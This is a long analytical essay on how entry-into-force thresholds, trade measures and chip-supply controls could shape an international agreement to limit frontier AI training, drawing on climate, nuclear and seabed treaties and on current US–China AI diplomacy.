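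Setting a date when the threshold will fall can also weaken the incentive to ratify now. In the experiment by Gerber and colleagues, players seemed less willing to join at the first attempt when they knew that three participants would be enough at the second. Such a date makes most sense where negotiators fear a veto more than free riding, because a state that wants concessions can then only delay the treaty, and it loses bargaining power as the date approaches.

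The test-ban treaty has a weaker kind of deadline. Article XIV let the states that had ratified ask for a conference on speeding up ratification if the treaty was not in force after three years. The conference can encourage governments to ratify but can't change the threshold. China, Egypt and Israel reaffirmed their support for the treaty's purpose at the fourteenth conference in September 2025 (CTBTO, 2025), but none of them has ratified it since.

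The 1994 agreement on seabed mining put a deadline on provisional application instead. Provisional application began in November 1994 and would end after four years unless at least seven of the states that had invested early in seabed mining, including five developed countries, had agreed to be bound. This gave those states time to ratify, but they could not benefit from the new rules indefinitely without doing so. They met the condition in 1996.

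### When membership falls below the threshold

Some treaties lapse if too many parties withdraw. The Genocide Convention of 1948 needed 20 ratifications to enter into force and would end if withdrawals left it with fewer than 16 parties. Because of this gap, one or two withdrawals soon after it entered into force could not have ended it.

Whether such a rule helps depends on the game. In the five-state dilemma, a lapse rule gives the three members a reason to stay, because a state that leaves can no longer free ride on the other two.

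With trade measures, the effect is the opposite, because a departure that ends the treaty also ends the tariffs. In the trade example with all five states as members, this lapse rule reduces what a state loses by leaving from 9 to 5, just as a threshold of five reduces what it loses by refusing to join. With three members the problem is worse, because each gets 12 by staying, 15 by leaving if the treaty survives and 17 by leaving if it lapses.

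A treaty that relies on trade measures should therefore usually survive a few departures. If membership falls below the tipping point, though, the remaining parties may be worse off than with no treaty, so they need a way to stop. They could agree in advance to suspend the burdensome obligations and the tariffs after a notice period long enough to look for new members. If suspension required a vote of the remaining parties, a departing state could not trigger it alone and would have to expect tariffs at least until the vote.

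## Whether an agreement on frontier AI would have a tipping point

Negotiators can set a threshold at the tipping point only if there is one. The five-state prisoners' dilemma had none until trade measures created one. Whether an agreement on frontier AI would need such measures depends on how much a government would gain by pressing ahead while others held back. If the gain were large, the parties would need something valuable to withhold from that government.

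Proposals for such an agreement usually limit training AI models rather than running them, which is called inference. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a plan in which states would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute (computing capacity) and check one another's data centres. Training is easier to police because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field.

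### Two views of the race

If winning at AI is what matters, a country's best response to a rival that slows down is to speed up, because winning has become easier. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes two American leaders who talk about AI in terms of winning and losing. President Trump wrote in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that with rushed regulation the United States "will lose the race to China". The article also quotes Alex Capri, a lecturer at the National University of Singapore, who says the two countries "face a prisoner's dilemma".

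According to Capri, each country accelerates "to avoid falling victim to the other". That motive fits a coordination game at least as well as a prisoners' dilemma. In a prisoners' dilemma, a government would accelerate even if it knew its rival had stopped. But a government that accelerates only because it fears its rival would lose its reason to do so if it had proof that the rival had stopped.

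The opposing view is that uncontrolled superintelligence would ruin the winner too. Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, writes that the danger of human extinction is "growing by the day". VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence. A government that believed this would not want to race against a rival that had stopped, because winning would not be worth the risk.

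William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two Berkeley professors who helped write a plan for a pause, start from this second view. Holliday explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that they studied only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause if each can be confident that the other is pausing. They therefore assume a coordination game. Their plan can show how two such governments might cooperate, but not that the real governments have these preferences.

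### How beliefs about risk change the game

A small example shows what separates the two views. Two states each decide whether to race or restrain themselves. If both restrain, each gets 0. A state that races alone and keeps control of its AI gains 10, while the other loses 10. If both race and keep control, they stay level and get 0. If either loses control, both lose 90. The numbers are invented, and the columns differ only in how likely a loss of control is:

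| Chance of losing control if one races / if both race | 5% / 8% | 20% / 25% | 50% / 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from racing alone | 5 | −10 | −40 |
| Payoff if both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff if both race | −7.2 | −22.5 | −67.5 |
| Payoff from restraining alone | −14 | −26 | −50 |

In the first column, a state does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race, so this is a prisoners' dilemma. In the second, a state does better by racing if the other races and holding back if the other holds back, so this is a coordination game. In the third, a state does better by holding back even if the other races, so neither needs a treaty to restrain it.

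With these payoffs, racing alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 10 per cent. If the prize were 30 instead of 10, racing alone would remain worthwhile up to 25 per cent, and the second column would become a prisoners' dilemma too. Two officials with the same goals can therefore disagree about which game they are in because one puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 20, and no experiment can settle that disagreement in advance.

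This is a coordination game only if both governments are worried. If one of them puts the risk at 5 per cent, it will race whatever the other does, and the other's best response, shown in the second column, is to race too.

### Leads and cheating

The example treats the two states as equal. Suppose instead that one of them, facing the risks in the first column, is 95 per cent sure of winning if both race and keep control. It then expects a payoff of about 1 from the race and 0 from an agreement, so it would turn down even an agreement that everyone was certain to obey.

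Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, takes a similar position. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), he calls the "substantial lead" of American laboratories the country's best protection against foreign AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, instead values the lead because it gives democracies room to slow down, and he wants them to keep it as large as possible.

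The lead may also be too small to show which country will win. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both governments expect to win, each will undervalue an agreement, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

Detection matters in both games, but for different reasons. In the first column, a state can gain 5 by secretly breaking an agreement, but it gets −7.2 if the other state notices in time and starts racing too. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being caught in time is below 41 per cent.

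In the second column, neither state wants to cheat a partner that is restraining itself, but each has to trust that the partner is doing so. A state should restrain itself if it thinks the other is more than 26 per cent likely to do the same. If the loss from falling behind were 30 instead of 10, it would have to be 66 per cent sure. Capri's fear of falling victim matters most in this case. Inspections could reassure such a state even if cheating carried no penalty.

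For now, large-scale cheating would be hard to hide. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable current models. *AI breakout time*, a forum post, borrows a measure from the nuclear deal with Iran, which is how long a violator would need to reach the forbidden capability. Inspectors have to find the violation within that time, and several months gives them a reasonable chance.

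Better training methods will shorten it. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years. Progress might slow if researchers had less compute for experiments, but Barnett expects a pause of more than a few months would also need some limits on research.

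Cheaters could also divide a training run among distant sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, so the method is not yet a working way around an agreement, but it could become one.

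### What parties could withhold

The United States and China would each reach the tipping point in the second column when the other joined. Most other governments couldn't train a frontier model, so they would give up little by promising not to. They could still undermine an agreement by hosting data centres or supplying parts for a state that stayed out. What the parties could withhold matters to these governments and to a reluctant great power.

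Parties to the Montreal Protocol had their own reasons to keep its trade ban, the ban prevented leakage, and most outsiders couldn't easily replace the trade they lost. Advanced chips come closest to offering the same advantages. About 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips come from one company, TSMC in Taiwan, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies other bottlenecks: only the Dutch firm ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. The paper also argues that no country could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because such a factory is too large and complex.

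This concentration gives a few governments the leverage. A treaty between the United States and China could not cut off supply to others without the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, and China's claim to Taiwan would make it hard for Taiwan to join as a state. Tariffs on non-members hurt them more with each country that joins, but a supply cutoff might hurt them little until the last major supplier joined, and then suddenly much more.

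Companies can use chips through cloud computing without owning them, so they can get around a ban on chip sales unless it also covers rented chips. American guidance used to treat such rentals as outside export controls, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), issued a rule to close this gap, and it took effect on 19 November.

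Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The rule applies worldwide and can also cover chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

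*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. That is less than 1 per cent of the chips in Fithian's estimate for Astra. The Commerce Department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The rule therefore contains a trade measure against third countries, although the measure depends on how they treat Chinese customers rather than on whether they have joined a treaty.

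Withholding finished models would be much less effective. Barnett notes that the largest openly published models take up around one terabyte, so anyone can copy them onto an ordinary hard drive. Companies can refuse to run their models for foreign customers, but those customers can often use an open model instead. Refusing also doesn't stop those customers' governments from training their own models.

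Market access is another source of pressure. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, suggests that "middle powers" could require AI agents to meet certain standards before entering their markets. That would matter to a company that sells abroad, but much less to a government that wants AI for its army or intelligence services.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", their plan to use the chip bottleneck to stop frontier training for about ten years. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an article by three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarises the plan. Mint published the article in English.

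Chipmakers would first stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations needed for training. Some of these chips could have an approved model built into their circuits. Meanwhile, governments would find and register the existing training chips, check that nobody was using them for forbidden training, and retire them as replacements arrived. Scientists could still use some training chips openly at internationally governed sites.

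Under an agreement on frontier AI, states would keep the commercial benefits of today's AI, so they would give up less than under a ban on all AI. In the five-state example, this corresponds to a lower cost of contributing, which makes a tipping point easier to reach.

Cutting off an outsider's training chips would make it harder for that state to race, but it wouldn't give it a reason to join, because members would get no training chips under the plan either. Inference-only chips could give it a reason to join if only members were allowed to buy them.

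The parties would have good reason to deny outsiders the chips used for training. A state that had stopped its own frontier training would not want to help another overtake it, just as Montreal's parties did not want factories elsewhere to take over the CFC trade. A threat to cut off inference-only chips would be less credible. Manufacturers would lose sales, and an outsider that bought such chips would pose little danger of restarting the race, so some parties would probably want exceptions.

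Leakage is a greater problem for chips that already exist. Fithian argues that owners can't easily hide such expensive equipment, because they buy it through normal channels and claim it on their taxes. Barnett is less confident, because smuggled chips may leave no purchase or tax records. He adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and that researchers might move to countries that refuse inspections.

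Fithian says China has come closest to making its own supply, but can build only the second-best type of lithography machine and still buys components abroad. He thinks a superpower that refused to pause could be "slowed down a lot", though imposing a pause on it would be much harder than agreeing on one.

China could also retaliate. Eichengreen and his co-authors list refined rare earths among the bottlenecks in chipmaking, and China refines most of the world's supply. In Barrett's model, if outsiders retaliate, more states must join before membership becomes worthwhile.

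The paper acknowledges that leaders may lack the patience for a long pause, and that a count of existing chips might be incomplete. It relies on the logic of a repeated game, in which a state that breaks the agreement gains now but loses more when the others respond. That logic fits the first column of the example if the other states discover violations in time. It is less convincing if one successful training run would give the violator a permanent advantage, because there would be no later round in which to punish it.

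### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), a report by Robert Trager and co-authors, proposed restricting trade in products as well as chips. States would create an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions, not individual companies or AI projects, for enforcing international standards. Certified states would ban imports from uncertified states if the goods' supply chains embody AI. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified states, and the organisation could make both bans a condition of certification.

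If states must adopt the bans to be certified, each newly certified state closes one more market to those outside. Uncertified states therefore lose more trade as membership grows, which is how a trade measure creates a tipping point. Certification is also one answer to Barrett's question about who may decide that a state deserves a penalty. It resembles the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-parties that could prove they were following the rules.

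The import ban would be hard to enforce because customs officers can't see how a factory made its goods. Montreal's parties didn't ban circuit boards cleaned with CFCs for the same reason, and AI leaves even fewer traces in a finished product. As more companies use AI in design, accounting and logistics, a ban on goods made using AI anywhere in their supply chains would, taken literally, cover almost everything an uncertified country exports.

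Such a ban would be severe enough to hurt, but it would also hurt importing states, which would be tempted not to enforce it. A ban limited to AI services and products that contain AI would hurt importing states less. It would also prevent one form of leakage, in which a company moves its AI work to a country with weak rules and sells the results back to certified markets. Domestic companies would have a commercial reason to support it.

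Certification would put the most pressure on a country that sells much of its AI abroad and has a small home market. The United States and China each have a large home market, and neither depends on foreign customers for its military systems, which the proposal doesn't cover. Certification therefore looks better suited to bringing in other states once those two have agreed than to bringing in either of them.

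### When the trade is already restricted

Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol stood to lose trade they still had, but the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. A treaty could make these restrictions permanent if China stayed out, but Beijing has no reason to expect them to end without a treaty.

The trade example with free trade worth 3 per partner shows the difference. Suppose four states have cut off trade with the fifth and then form a treaty among themselves. The fifth gets 13 by staying out, since it benefits from their contributions and has no trade to lose. If it joins, it gets 10 if the restrictions remain and 22 if the members lift them. Its only reason to join is therefore the promise to lift the restrictions. The European concession on WTO entry was a similar inducement for Russia to ratify Kyoto.

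That promise would be hard to make credible. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, argues that limited manufacturing capacity has made chips scarce, so every chip sent to China is one fewer for American companies. Washington can therefore withhold chips easily, but supplying them would put American companies at a disadvantage. The United States also restricts chips to stay ahead of China, and it would still want to stay ahead after China had joined.

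Supplying the chips could also weaken the agreement. If China received large numbers of training chips as a reward for restraint, it could restart the race sooner after leaving. Inference-only chips would reduce this danger, so they are probably the most plausible reward. But Washington might object because China could use them to run military AI.

The reward may also lose value as China develops its own chips. The most advanced American chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. Bessent said in November that these companies had placed few orders as they "try to build out their own chip stack", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought they were "probably many years behind", but he was defending American policy and may have overstated the gap.

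Lifting every restriction could still be valuable to China despite weak demand for the H200, because China still cannot buy better chips or the best lithography machines. International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reports that, earlier in the week Bessent spoke, Nvidia said it had stopped selling H200s to China. Bessent expected no change in government policy. Each further restriction gives Washington something more it could offer to lift, but it also gives China another reason to stop relying on American suppliers.

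### Washington and Beijing

Trump has also publicly objected to limits for reasons other than China. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reports that in September he said American law already bans dangerous technologies and punishes companies for the harm they cause. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, the term his administration uses for AI in general. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said people had to be careful with it.

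Chinese leaders have spoken more readily about the danger. In June 2026 President Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control", and in July he called for countries to work together to keep AI under human control. But Beijing has rejected calls to slow down. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing sees such calls as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance". When Amodei called for democracies to keep their lead, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that "narratives of threat" disrupt the global governance of AI.

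Some Chinese academics share the suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, only days before it called for a slowdown.

A freeze would leave China behind the United States, so mutual restraint may be worth less than 0 to Beijing. In the first column of the example, a state that lost more than 7.2 from being frozen in second place would prefer the race. Washington may also reject limits, because it expects to stay ahead. If these are the two governments' real preferences, no threshold would bring both in. But public statements are imperfect evidence of preferences, since a government that might accept limits in return for chips has reason to appear reluctant.

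The two governments have agreed on smaller steps. After a summit in Washington in late September, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other.

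Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that a person should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted regulation.

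Commanders have their own reasons not to hand major military decisions to a machine, so this understanding is weak evidence of whether either government would limit training. Bessent said it would not affect the competition between the two countries. "There's no turning back on this," he said of AI development.

McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. The American think tank IFP wants the United States to use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying limits before either side agrees to any. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, doubts that a coordinated slowdown is the right way to approach China, and suggests starting with shared cybersecurity practices and technical talks between lower-level officials.

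## Entry-into-force options for a frontier AI agreement

If Washington and Beijing did come to prefer mutual restraint, an agreement would still need a clause setting out who must ratify it before it takes effect. Researchers have published several draft agreements with detailed provisions on chips and training runs, but they have given much less thought to this clause.

### What the existing texts require

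Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the fullest draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips under inspection, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

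None of the text's fifteen articles sets a condition for entry into force, so treaty law's default would apply, and every state that negotiated it would have to consent to be bound. If forty governments negotiated it, any one of them could block it, even one with hardly any AI chips.

Scher and colleagues are more definite in the commentary beside the articles. They think no agreement is viable unless the United States and China are both parties, and they built the institutions around those two countries. The Executive Council starts with only these two members and decides by consensus. It can amend the treaty for everyone, while the other parties can only recommend amendments. A training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in any member state needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. An entry clause naming the two countries would only make explicit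 a requirement that the rest of the text already implies.

A related version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has similar limits and also lacks an entry-into-force clause, but it divides power differently. Its 15-seat council consists of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected members, and it makes most decisions by majority vote.

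The difference matters most for surprise inspections. In the website version, a majority of the council can order one. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council must agree unanimously, so either superpower could veto an inspection of its own data centres. The superpowers would then have to rely on their own intelligence services, which the draft encourages. Smaller states would probably prefer the website version and the superpowers the other, so the choice of council affects how many states ratify the treaty and which ones.

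Under both drafts, parties would normally refuse to sell non-parties AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips inside member states, though Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could ban this too. Parties may keep making and using AI chips under supervision, which the draft's commentary presents as a reason to join.

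A trade measure this strong makes the lack of a threshold more serious. If the treaty took effect with a few members, none of which made chips, those members would accept limits on their own training. Outsiders would lose nothing, because the members would have no chips to withhold.

Article XII goes beyond trade measures by allowing a party, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb the facilities of a state that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state has joined. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not obviously one. Parties can promise not to retaliate against one another for such strikes, but that promise would not bind a state outside the treaty. If the strikes were unlawful, a state that joined only because of the threat could also argue that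 its consent was void.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a milder Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Developers whose training runs exceeded a set amount of compute would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. States would give up less than under a ban, which should lower the tipping point. But the institutes the paper lists are in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, and a network limited to those would leave out China.

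The proposals in their review also differ widely on the compute limit. One treaty proposal sets it at 10²¹ operations, while the campaign group PauseAI sets it at 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher. The choice determines which states would have to give anything up. According to Scher and colleagues, sixteen H100 chips can perform 10²² operations in about a week, so they could reach 10²¹ in less than a day. A limit that low would affect university laboratories in many countries, and an entry clause that named only two countries would leave out most of the states concerned. Few states have a developer that a limit of 10²⁵ would affect.

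The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three from member states. That low threshold suits a treaty about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, because a government benefits from protecting its own citizens from abusive uses of AI whatever its neighbours do. The convention sets no limit on training and excludes national defence. Its threshold is therefore a poor guide for an agreement in which restraint could disadvantage a state that acted alone.

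### Naming the United States and China

The simplest clause would bring the agreement into force once both countries had ratified it. Either could block it by not ratifying, and neither would be bound before the other.

In the two-state example where racing carries a substantial risk of disaster, a state that holds back alone does worse than it would if both raced. A threshold of two protects the first government to ratify, because the agreement binds neither state until both have ratified. It does not protect against a partner that ratifies and then cheats.

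Other states would remain free to race, but they would probably need time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The two governments could use that time to bring in the rest of the world by offering access to supervised chips or threatening sanctions. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to follow, but they have no model or historical comparison to support this.

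A clause that named China and the United States would let each hold out for concessions. China might demand an end to American chip restrictions, and the United States might demand more intrusive inspections. But leaving China out of the clause wouldn't remove its bargaining power, because Congress would be unlikely to accept limits on the United States that didn't also bind its closest rival. Kyoto's parties, by contrast, would have lost little by going ahead without Russia.

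Requiring ratification by two named states, the United States and China, is safer than requiring it from 44, as the test-ban treaty does. But the agreement could still end in the same deadlock, since neither country has ratified the test ban.

### A share of the world's compute

Negotiators could instead require ratification by states that together hold a given share of the world's AI computing capacity, much as the Kyoto Protocol did with emissions. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance in their data, China 15 per cent and the European Union roughly 5 per cent, leaving about 5 per cent for everyone else. These figures are rough because the survey covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips.

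| Share required | Smallest group that meets it | Who could block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | United States | United States |
| 80% | United States and EU | United States |
| 86% | United States and China | United States, China |
| 91% | United States, China and others with 1% | United States, China |
| 96% | United States, China, EU and others with 1% | United States, China, EU |

Kyoto's 55 per cent threshold would work differently here because all countries other than the United States together have only 25 per cent. At any threshold above 25 per cent and up to 75 per cent, American ratification is both necessary and sufficient, so the United States could be bound alone.

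With a threshold of 80 per cent, the agreement could enter into force with the United States and the EU while China kept racing. China becomes indispensable only above 85 per cent, because all the other countries together account for 85 per cent. A threshold above that level has the same effect as naming the United States and China as required parties. Above 95 per cent, the EU could also block entry into force if its members acted together.

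A percentage threshold could still be easier to accept than a list of required countries, because it names no one. India objected to being named in the test-ban treaty. A percentage could also adapt if a third country built up a large share, provided the treaty used current figures instead of those from a fixed year.

But current figures would be hard to agree on. American companies own data centres in other countries, and Chinese companies rent chips abroad, so negotiators would have to decide whether to assign compute to the country where it is located, the owner's country or the user's country. Montreal and Kyoto both used figures from a fixed year before the negotiations. Doing the same for compute would prevent governments from building data centres to gain a veto, but AI capacity grows so quickly that the shares might be out of date before the treaty took effect.

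A compute-based threshold does give governments some reason to declare their chips, even though they have good reason to hide them from a treaty that limits their use. Suppose the threshold is 86 per cent and China has 15 of the world's 100 units of computing capacity. If China hides a third of its chips, the declared world total falls to 95, the other countries' 85 becomes 89 per cent of it, and China loses its veto. But a large country could exaggerate its capacity to gain a veto, so somebody would still have to check the figures.

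### Requiring the chip suppliers

A third kind of clause would name the countries that control the bottlenecks in chipmaking: the United States, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, and Japan, which supplies materials and equipment.

Taiwan could not ratify in the ordinary way, but Scher and colleagues point to a precedent for including it. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. An entry clause could require a similar declaration and inspection arrangement instead of ratification, though Beijing would have to accept the wording.

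Under this clause, the ban on selling chips to non-parties would start only when every essential supplier had joined, so it would work from the first day.

The clause would also give each supplier a veto. If the United States and China had ratified, and the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan each had an independent 90 per cent chance of following, all three would ratify only 73 per cent of the time. In the other 27 per cent of cases, the clause would block an agreement that both superpowers wanted. The real risk would probably be lower, since few governments would want to defy the United States and China together.

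But suppliers would have reasons to bargain. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, sales of chipmaking machines need the council's unanimous approval even when the buyer is a member, and the council can cap the number of AI chips made each year. The Dutch government would let two foreign governments decide how much of its most valuable technology it could export. It might ask for compensation or a seat on the council, which might admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", according to the draft's commentary.

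If the clause required ratification only by the suppliers, and not by China, Beijing would see it as the existing export controls in treaty form. Supplier ratifications therefore make more sense as a condition for the chip ban than for the limits on training. The Kigali Amendment also set separate entry-into-force conditions for its limits and its trade ban.

### Starting with middle powers

States that can't stop the AI race themselves could agree to keep certain AI products out of their markets. The closest step so far is the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* of September 2026, but it isn't a treaty and can't oblige its supporters to close their markets to anyone.

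The EU already regulates AI through access to its market. Under its AI Act, companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, have extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A coalition could adopt a common rule of this kind and bring it into force once enough countries that buy these models had joined.

The threshold should be a share of the market rather than a number of states, because a developer's decision to comply depends on how much profit it would lose by leaving the members' markets. Suppose each member's market provides 4 per cent of a developer's profit, and following the coalition's rules would cost it 15 per cent. The developer would refuse to comply if the coalition had three members, since leaving their markets would cost it only 12 per cent, but it would comply if there were four, since it would then lose 16 per cent. If the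 rule took effect with two members, their businesses would lose access to the product and the developer would change nothing.

Unlike a tipping point among states, this point concerns when companies comply, not when governments join. A government might still stay out so that its own businesses could use the best models.

A developer could also get around the rule by selling an older or smaller model inside the coalition while continuing to train larger ones for customers elsewhere or for its own research. Only a rule that applied to every model the company trained would prevent this, and coalition inspectors would need access to data centres in the United States or China to enforce it.

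No great power could veto such a coalition, and its members would have little AI development of their own to give up. Their main risk is the kind of retaliation the United States threatened over the shipping framework, and a minimum participation clause does not protect them against it. The coalition could withstand more pressure once it was large, but it would have to start small.

A coalition couldn't limit frontier training by itself, but it could still be useful before the superpowers agreed to anything. It could develop common audits and show that they work, and its members would be ready to join a wider treaty.

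### Reporting first and limits later

An agreement could also have two thresholds. Duties to report and admit inspectors would begin after a modest number of ratifications, and limits on training would begin once the United States and China had both accepted them.

An appendix by Scher and colleagues describes a sequence of this sort as one possibility, not a recommendation. The two governments would start with a joint declaration and research on verification. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the location and capacity of data centres, and warn each other before major training runs. Other countries could begin disclosing voluntarily. Limits on training would follow once the two had tested ways to check how chips are used.

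States give up less by reporting than by restraint, and reporting is useful even if some states stay out, as the test-ban treaty's monitoring network shows. In the five-state example, a reporting duty would be like having early members give up 1 instead of 5. Each member would still gain 2 from its own contribution if reports were as valuable as restraint, and would gain at least as much as it gave up if they were at least half as valuable. That assumes a state doesn't mind what its reports reveal. An attacker could use a list of data centres to choose targets, and a government with a secret lead might not want its rival to know how far ahead it is.

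The first stage would produce information that the second needs. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s or the equivalent. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their draft gives governments 120 days after entry into force to find and register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but the ban on large training runs would start at once. A separate reporting stage would let each side check the other's register before accepting limits. The registers would also supply audited figures for a compute-based threshold, if negotiators wanted one.

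Chips that report on their own use would make inspection easier, but they are not ready. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years to develop versions that could resist a capable government. Until then, inspectors would have to visit, or owners would have to switch the chips off.

A drawback of the delay is that a government that expected limits could use the reporting stage to hide chips, and companies could use it to train models. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets people keep using models trained before entry into force, even those far above the limit, and restricts only large amounts of further training. Every developer would therefore have a reason to finish its biggest training run before the second threshold was met, and the prospect of an agreement could temporarily speed up the race.

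Negotiators could reduce this incentive by choosing an earlier cut-off, such as the date of signature. Companies could still train large models between the cut-off and the date the limits took effect, but would have to stop using them after that date. Signatories' duty not to defeat the purpose of a treaty would also discourage this training, although it is too vague to stop a particular training run.

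### Time and American ratification

A slow entry into force does more harm in AI than in most fields. Scher and colleagues use the lowest of the rates that Barnett cites, a threefold fall each year in the computation needed for a given level of ability. If negotiators fixed the compute limit when they adopted the text, progress at that rate would weaken it while they waited:

| Treaty | Time from text to entry into force | Fall in computation needed over the same time |
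|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 11 months | About 3 times |
| Montreal Protocol | 15 months | About 4 times |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 4 years | About 100 times |
| Kyoto Protocol | 7 years | More than 2,000 times |

The draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations was a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek had used for its V3 model, which was near the frontier in August 2025. At a threefold improvement each year, that margin would have lasted until August 2026. The draft lets the head of its technical body tighten the limit within a day if necessary, but only once the treaty is in force. It would be better to let a preparatory commission update the limit before then, with the signatories' approval.

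If a clause gives the United States a veto, the agreement's entry into force depends on how the United States ratifies it. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, which neither the Kyoto Protocol nor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty obtained.

Congress can instead approve an agreement by ordinary law, with a majority in each house. It did so in 1972 for an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so this route is only somewhat easier. Presidents also join some agreements without a vote in Congress, as Barack Obama did with the Paris Agreement. Each route can count as American consent under an entry-into-force clause.

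A US president acting alone could ratify an AI agreement within days, but the next president could leave it as easily. A 1961 law is also an obstacle, because it requires a treaty or an act of Congress for agreements that limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. It is unclear whether a data centre counts as an armament, and the answer might depend on whether the armed forces used it.

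The president would probably also need new laws to stop private companies from training models. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law that applied it to American companies until October 1998. An AI agreement that gave members 120 days to register their chips could not wait 18 months for such a law. Its entry-into-force clause could count only ratifications by states that had already passed the necessary laws. That would delay entry into force, but no state would have to comply while a partner was still drafting its legislation.

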